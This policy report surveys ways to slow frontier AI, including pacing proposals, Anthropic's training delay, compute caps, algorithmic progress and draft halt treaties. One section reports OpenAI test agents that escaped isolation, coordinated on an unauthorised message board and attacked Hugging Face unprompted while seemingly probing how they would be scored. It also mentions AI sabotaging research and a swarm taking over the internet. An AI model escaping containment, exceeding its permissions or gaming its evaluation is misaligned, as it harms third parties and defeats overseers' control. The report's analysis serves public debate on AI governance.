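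### Four ways to slow AI through American law

The AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, has proposed slowing AI development instead of permanently banning it. In August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published four options for pacing in *How to pace the US frontier*. They had spent less than a week on the ideas and called them tentative. They thought the government could start pacing with almost no preparation, but that preparing first would make pacing cheaper and more effective.

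They would first temporarily pause work on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers, leaving none for training. The pause would last until the government had a system under which training could resume.

Regulation could let some training continue. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training stronger models. Outside auditors would check the split.

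To discourage companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, Lifland and colleagues would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the share of chips reserved for safety. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then be giving its methods to its competitors. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming, and could raise the required shares if progress was too fast.

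The third option, which would replace the second, limits which models companies can use for AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it to help build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or give the next model its own goals.

Lifland and his co-authors think the fourth option would be best if a government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law would set a limit, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. A company could then advance if it had a strong safety case, or choose a safer design, even one that was ten times less efficient. The example limit is very permissive, since a risk of 1% every month compounds to about 11% over a year.

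Assessors can't measure existential risk as directly as auditors can count chips, so they would have to rely heavily on judgement. Lifland and his colleagues concede that this makes the fourth option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Such a government could approve only its friends' models, the kind of abuse Ngo worries about. The fixed shares in the second option would leave officials less room for favouritism, but would treat dangerous and safe models alike.

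### Where American politics stands

Many Americans want limits on AI, but it is less clear how much economic harm they would accept to get them. The poll released with the 2025 statement on superintelligence found that most respondents favored waiting until scientists agreed it was safe. One reader of Karnofsky's post thought a strongly enforced global pause would also be popular. Another expected support to collapse if a long pause on chips ruined Nvidia, put many people out of work and hurt the stock market. Polls that leave out such harm cannot settle this disagreement.

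Other worries about AI could bring in more supporters. A poll cited in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) found that Americans had grown more concerned over the previous year about AI's environmental effects. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both oppose data centres. But someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may not care whether the company builds it elsewhere.

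Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that AI had decided few races. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and industry-funded groups did poorly, and considered strong legislation now much more likely.

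President Trump is still a major obstacle. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. In November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

New federal law could also weaken the rules that already exist. According to CSIS, the US government's stated goal is a national framework that can override state laws and reduce the burden on companies. Depending on what Congress put in it, such a framework could replace the duties in California, New York and Illinois with stricter or weaker ones. Casar thinks his narrower bill against recursive self-improvement might attract some Republicans, but overriding a presidential veto would require two-thirds of the votes in each house.

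## How much time can companies buy by slowing down themselves?

A company can slow down without government action. It can delay training a model, train it but keep it from customers, or bar its own researchers from using it. Delaying training holds back one model, while researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have. Keeping a model from customers prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Barring researchers from using it slows the next generation, though customers might not notice any change.

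Companies and their staff began to discuss such steps seriously in the summer of 2026, after an accident at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed the attacks at the end of July, but outsiders didn't learn how serious they were until August.

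That month the evaluator METR published its own investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The think tank IFP later put the number who had signed above 1,300. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

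In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore made the letter sound stronger than it was. The signatories said their employers had not slowed down themselves because every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

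### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

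Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
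2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some such agreements would raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that those governments comply.

The first step would not slow anything down by itself, but it would let outsiders see whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Amodei thought slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. He now believed that "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

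### How the industry and the White House responded

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial, said that Amodei's counterpart at Google's AI laboratory had also joined the call. Demis Hassabis runs that laboratory, Google DeepMind, and one signatory of the employees' letter had already listed him among the leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down. None of this committed their companies to a date or an amount of slowdown.

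Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. He advised people to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia earns its money by selling AI chips, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

The White House accepted part of the plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, which Amodei later welcomed. He also welcomed its work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But neither measure limits how fast an American company can develop AI.

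Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most.

### What Anthropic held back in November

Amodei announced more concrete measures on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing without one.

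| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and work on existing models |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Use new models inside the company |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Do that research with older models |

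Anthropic delayed the training mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident caused the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

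One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the delay was real, but evaluators with good access to the company's plans and computing records could.

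### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

The day after Amodei's announcement, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Progress in the model depends partly on companies' supply of chips, which grows on a fixed schedule, and partly on how well AI chooses and runs experiments. The forecasters use the model to estimate how long a particular policy would delay a given level of AI. They report medians because the possible dates vary widely.

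The result is so much smaller than six weeks because the delay does not stop research. Anthropic's staff can still look for better training methods, with help from the models they already have, and can still make those models more capable through post-training. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply what they have learned, so the new model may be better than the one they would have started in November.

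In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a broader limit on pretraining to create an overhang for the same reason. Post-training alone may even be enough to turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems.

Two to three days is about 5–7% of six weeks, so it is as if research had continued at about 94% of its normal speed. Most of the lost 6% would be the help researchers would have had from the new model if it had arrived on time. The forecasters' model is more complicated than this rough calculation, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay.

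The 14-day wait could achieve more than the training delay, though it looks less impressive, because it affects the research itself and applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In his essay, Amodei also suggested that a law could at first require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Longer delays need stronger measures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year.

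| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
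| The same 60–90-day wait | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | The period of explosive progress | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research can continue during a wait because researchers still have the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation that assumes six more generations before people lose control and no progress at all during each wait. Even then, waiting 14 days each time adds up to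 only 84 days.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint and use that checkpoint only for safety tests until the wait is over. Training could continue during the wait. The proposal would guarantee testers a period with each version, but a company could start the wait with an early checkpoint if the rules treated it as close enough to the finished model.

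All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) used a similar model but assumed that AI would improve more slowly at judging whether an experiment's results have real value, which is hard to measure. That one change moved the date from June 2027 to February 2029. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the exact length of a delay.

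The forecasters also measured delay, which was not Anthropic's main aim. If the six weeks let Anthropic protect a dangerous model from thieves, they could be worth much more than two or three days of delay. But they would provide almost none of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

### Would rivals follow?

If one company slows down and the others do not, someone else may build dangerous AI almost as soon. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices because they compete for staff, customers and favourable news coverage. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them. After a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

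This is his own account, and copying a safety test is easier than giving up six weeks of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) also objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. Amodei admits part of this problem. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

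There are signs that rivals might accept shared limits. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to improve their models past certain points until people can better understand and monitor AI. Those points could be set using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues would welcome such a limit if a reasonable third party judged whether companies kept to it, though a company might find ways to make a capable model score badly. The proposal depends on other companies agreeing, so it is a smaller sacrifice than Anthropic's delay.

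A company that doubts its rivals will slow down too may decide it is safer to keep going. One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out alone.

A company has more reason to try stopping if it can start again later. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment or products, and resume if rivals do not follow. Suppose that things would go well 95% of the time if everyone stopped, and that a failed attempt would shrink the company's lead and reduce the chance of things going well from 80% to 78%. The attempt would then be worth making if the chance that rivals followed was above about 12%. If the company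 could never resume, that chance would have to be above about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the option to resume can lower the threshold for trying. Irving warns that companies may find such a plan hard to carry out, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

Scott Alexander opposes campaigning mainly for companies to stop unilaterally, though he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants to keep the fallback of having the more careful companies get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead to work on safety. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this amounts to the same plan as trying to dominate the world with AI, since both rely on the "good guys" getting there first. Häggström thinks that a company on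 course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

### Slow down, or stop and negotiate?

Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small.

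Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They think learning how to align superintelligence with high confidence would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. So they consider an agreement probably necessary, whereas Amodei treats coordination with China as one useful step among several.

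Lifland and his colleagues disagree less with Amodei about what to do if negotiations fail. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence whatever happened, they would have American companies resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the US government tried to slow China down. Amodei also wants to slow down without losing the lead, but Lifland and his colleagues would try for a deal first.

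## How does a compute cap work, and what wears it down?

A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it likes. A compute cap would take that choice away. Governments can control chips more easily than data or ideas. Aguirre points out that, given good rules, inspectors can count and audit computing power with little ambiguity. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on machines from ASML.

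AI chips are also quite different from the ones in ordinary computers. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals for preventing extinction by AI, noted that only a few major data centres were then powerful enough for advanced AI development. A government could therefore restrict frontier training without regulating people's laptops.

Manufacturers could build limits into the chips. Aguirre suggests giving each chip a list of the chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. A chip could also stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence.

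### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate the training compute of a language model before they start, using the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

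Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times a cap of 10²⁴. To comply, its developer could keep the model the same size and train it on a sixth of the tokens, or reduce both the model's size and the number of tokens by a factor of about 2.4. Either way, the model would probably be less capable.

Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss smaller clusters that could also reach the cap. An H100 running at half its top speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach the cap in about 23 days and a hundred in under eight months.

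The formula covers only pretraining, so a cap would also need a rule like California's that counts later training.

### The Miotti–Wasil treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil. Its cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and applies to armies as well as companies. Developers who used between 10²¹ FLOP and the cap would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as those on information security and outside audits. MIRI's later proposal has the same cap but a higher threshold for monitoring.

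The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence no matter how little computation they need. The ban would still apply if somebody found an extremely efficient method, but inspectors would then face the same problem of definition as the courts under the Sanders-Casar bill.

States would have to ban possessing and using models above the cap, as well as developing them. Taken literally, that would outlaw DeepSeek-R1 and every larger model in use today. MIRI's version lets people keep existing models, which would be much easier for a government to defend to its voters.

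Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They would also negotiate to set up an international agency responsible for adjusting the cap. In the draft, the limits are expected to fall over time because better methods will let people build dangerous systems with less computation. The agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

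The draft has no formula for how far the cap should fall each year, so states might have to argue about every reduction. States that had just paid for large data centres would have a reason to want a small one. The agency would also do its own research on very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. Depending on what that research involved, the agency could end up with the most advanced AI while setting the limit for everyone else.

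### How better methods wear down a cap

A cap limits how much computation developers use, but they can still learn to use it more efficiently. Better network designs, training procedures and data let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from data.

Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year. The example run, which needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, would need 2 × 10²⁴ after one year and would fit under the cap after about 1.6 years (log 6 ÷ log 3). The same cap would then allow a model as capable as one it used to forbid. To keep the limit on capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years.

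Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at this rate a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett warns that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at only about 1.6 times when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. On that measure, the compute needed halves every two months. One reader of the post thought 60 was too high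 but agreed that 3 was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

One H100 would take about 380 years to do the example run today. The table applies these rates to that run, and its last column shows when one H100 could do it in a year.

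| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Run fits under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ after | Cap needed after two years to hold capability still | One H100 could do the run in a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 3.8 years | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12.6 years |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.6 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.4 years |
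| 6 times | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1 year | 2.8 × 10²² | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 9 months | 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 5 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |

At the lowest rate, states could keep the cap up to date by meeting once a year in Geneva. At the highest rate, the cap would be 60 times too loose by the next meeting. However, the example run is only slightly larger than DeepSeek-R1's. A model able to take over would probably need more computation, so it would be longer before its run could fit on one chip.

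### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Some past algorithmic gains may have depended on growth in computing power, which a cap would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, and the compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the measured gains would have been much smaller without that growth.

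Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could get the full benefit. But Davidson thinks this effect only slightly inflates the progress that companies measure, because they probably compare methods every few months. Researchers under a cap would also start looking for methods that are effective in runs smaller than the cap.

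Better data could help them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined the published methods of one year with the public data of another. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han warn that carefully chosen data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor material too.

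### The acceleration of 2026

The newest evidence is from Pachocki (2026), who published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

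Loss falls when a company uses more computation and also when it uses computation better. The curve does not separate the two, so it does not show that methods now become seven times as efficient each year, and seven cannot simply replace the three in the calculation above. If better methods caused much of the change, estimates based on earlier years are probably too low, and recursive self-improvement could push the rate higher still.

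gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it may have solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its waiting chips to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining results although they came out almost three years apart, which fits this account. gw presents it only as the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the recent speed may not last, but it also shows how quickly a company can use up a backlog.

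General measures of capability have not shown a matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

### What training compute leaves out

Much of the recent progress has come after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at a task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-5 also beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Had GPT-5 followed the growth of earlier GPT models, its pretraining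 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

A treaty can count reinforcement learning towards the cap. Developers would then have to divide a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and other training, but they could still find better ways to divide it.

Pachocki's idea of limiting loss would avoid one weakness of a compute cap, because a loss limit does not become looser as pretraining becomes more efficient. But developers could still improve a model through reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same pattern holds at the leading companies, which Ivanov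 is not sure of, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. As Lorica summarizes the objections, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the extra time to find better ways to train. Companies could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

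Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try several approaches. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model could write a million tokens of reasoning for about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training it took as much computation as 30 million such answers, and a cap on training would not limit any of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up at about the time developers expanded both reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use. The fourth showed no acceleration, perhaps because models had only five attempts and no outside tools.

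Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose the example model generates 10¹² tokens and a developer uses them to train a model a tenth of its size. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10²², so the total stays well below the cap. The small model could still gain abilities that originally took far more computation to produce.

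A treaty could also count the stronger model's training compute toward the cap, but inspectors would have to find out where a developer's training text came from. Distillation also becomes less useful if everyone keeps to the cap, because the strongest models to copy would be old ones.

### The overhang objection

Karnofsky's fear of an overhang applies to any cap that limits only training, since companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers and improving their methods until the cap ended. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If a two-year cap held training runs to the size of today's largest, while the supply of chips kept pace with that trend and methods became three times as efficient each year, companies could use 25 times as much compute nine times as efficiently as soon as the cap ended. That would equal a 225-fold increase in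 training compute, and safety researchers would have little time to study the models in between.

Limiting chip production as well would shrink the jump. If the number of chips stayed the same, only the ninefold gain from better methods would remain. The Miotti–Wasil draft requires states to report the location of their large chip stocks but does not limit chip production, so it leaves most of this overhang in place. But without large training runs to prepare for, companies would probably buy fewer chips than the trend suggests.

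Even a 225-fold jump would only bring AI to about where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues therefore argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments could also raise the cap a little at a time, or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. For example, if companies had to move chips from research to serving customers, they could later move them back.

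Raising the cap gradually works only while governments control it. The draft treaty lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, and a company in that state could then use everything it had saved up. Thieves could also take unused methods and give them to developers who ignored the cap. And since the jump grows every year, governments may become increasingly afraid to end the cap.

### Why some proposals also restrict research

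Limiting chips doesn't stop methods from improving, and better methods wear down the cap and add to the overhang. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research that produces better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would like Pachocki's proposal much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. If a ban slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.6, the example run would fit on a single H100 after 12.6 years instead of 5.4.

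One cost of this to the public would be more expensive AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms alone cutting it about threefold. Many of the discoveries that make AI cheaper to use also make it cheaper to train, so banning only the dangerous ones would be hard.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as research. Most of the gains that Patel and Han measured came from better collections of text, which a ban on new network designs would not cover. Extending the ban to data would make it apply to people whose job is filtering web pages.

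Enforcing such a ban would mean reading researchers' papers and code, and perhaps their private messages, and punishing some of them for publishing their findings. Ngo has not made this argument about research bans, but his worry about power seems stronger here than for chips, because officials would be monitoring what people are thinking about rather than how much computing power a company has.

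Governments might avoid some of this by limiting the computation available for experiments without restricting papers. That could hold back methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. It would do much less to hold back improvements in data, since the largest runs in Patel and Han's study used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about six hours.

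## What would an international halt or slowdown agreement contain?

An agreement to limit AI worldwide must settle who sets the limit, who can grant exceptions and what happens to a country that ignores it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published a draft agreement that would halt the development of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal called Plan A, which would let development continue more slowly.

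### What developers could still train

Under the MIRI agreement, member states promise not to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also promise to prevent work that brings it materially closer. The agreement treats anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

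Besides capping the training of new models at 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement would limit further training of models that predate it to 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that much training in a little over two days. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot take back the downloaded copies, but they can stop people from making large improvements to them.

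Developers who want to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit their code, give inspectors access to their data and estimate the computation they will need. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing. They check that it uses only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The agreement's technical body can allow runs above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objects.

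The permission to keep using existing models is harder to justify now than when it was proposed. It relied on a judgment in August 2025 that running the models of the time would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, Amodei reported that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. A halt that began now would have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, and Scher and his co-authors warn that this would require more invasive measures.

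### Chips and research

The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

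Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 as a compromise. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the cap, even with a low-precision number format that makes the chips faster. A lower limit would leave violators with less computing power, but governments would have to find even smaller clusters.

Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The United States and China could jointly limit yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the agreement. This would shrink the overhang that the Miotti–Wasil draft leaves in place.

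The research rules would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and better ways to design or make AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

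American law has a precedent. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company discovers it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

To enforce the research ban, officials would interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers. They also suggest offering incentives, as an international centre did in the 1990s when it helped Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work.

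### Who would run a halt?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Each could veto any decision. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a vote on the council. A Director-General would manage the daily work and could tighten the compute limits or research rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

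An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It sets the same numerical limits on training and chips but spreads power among more countries.

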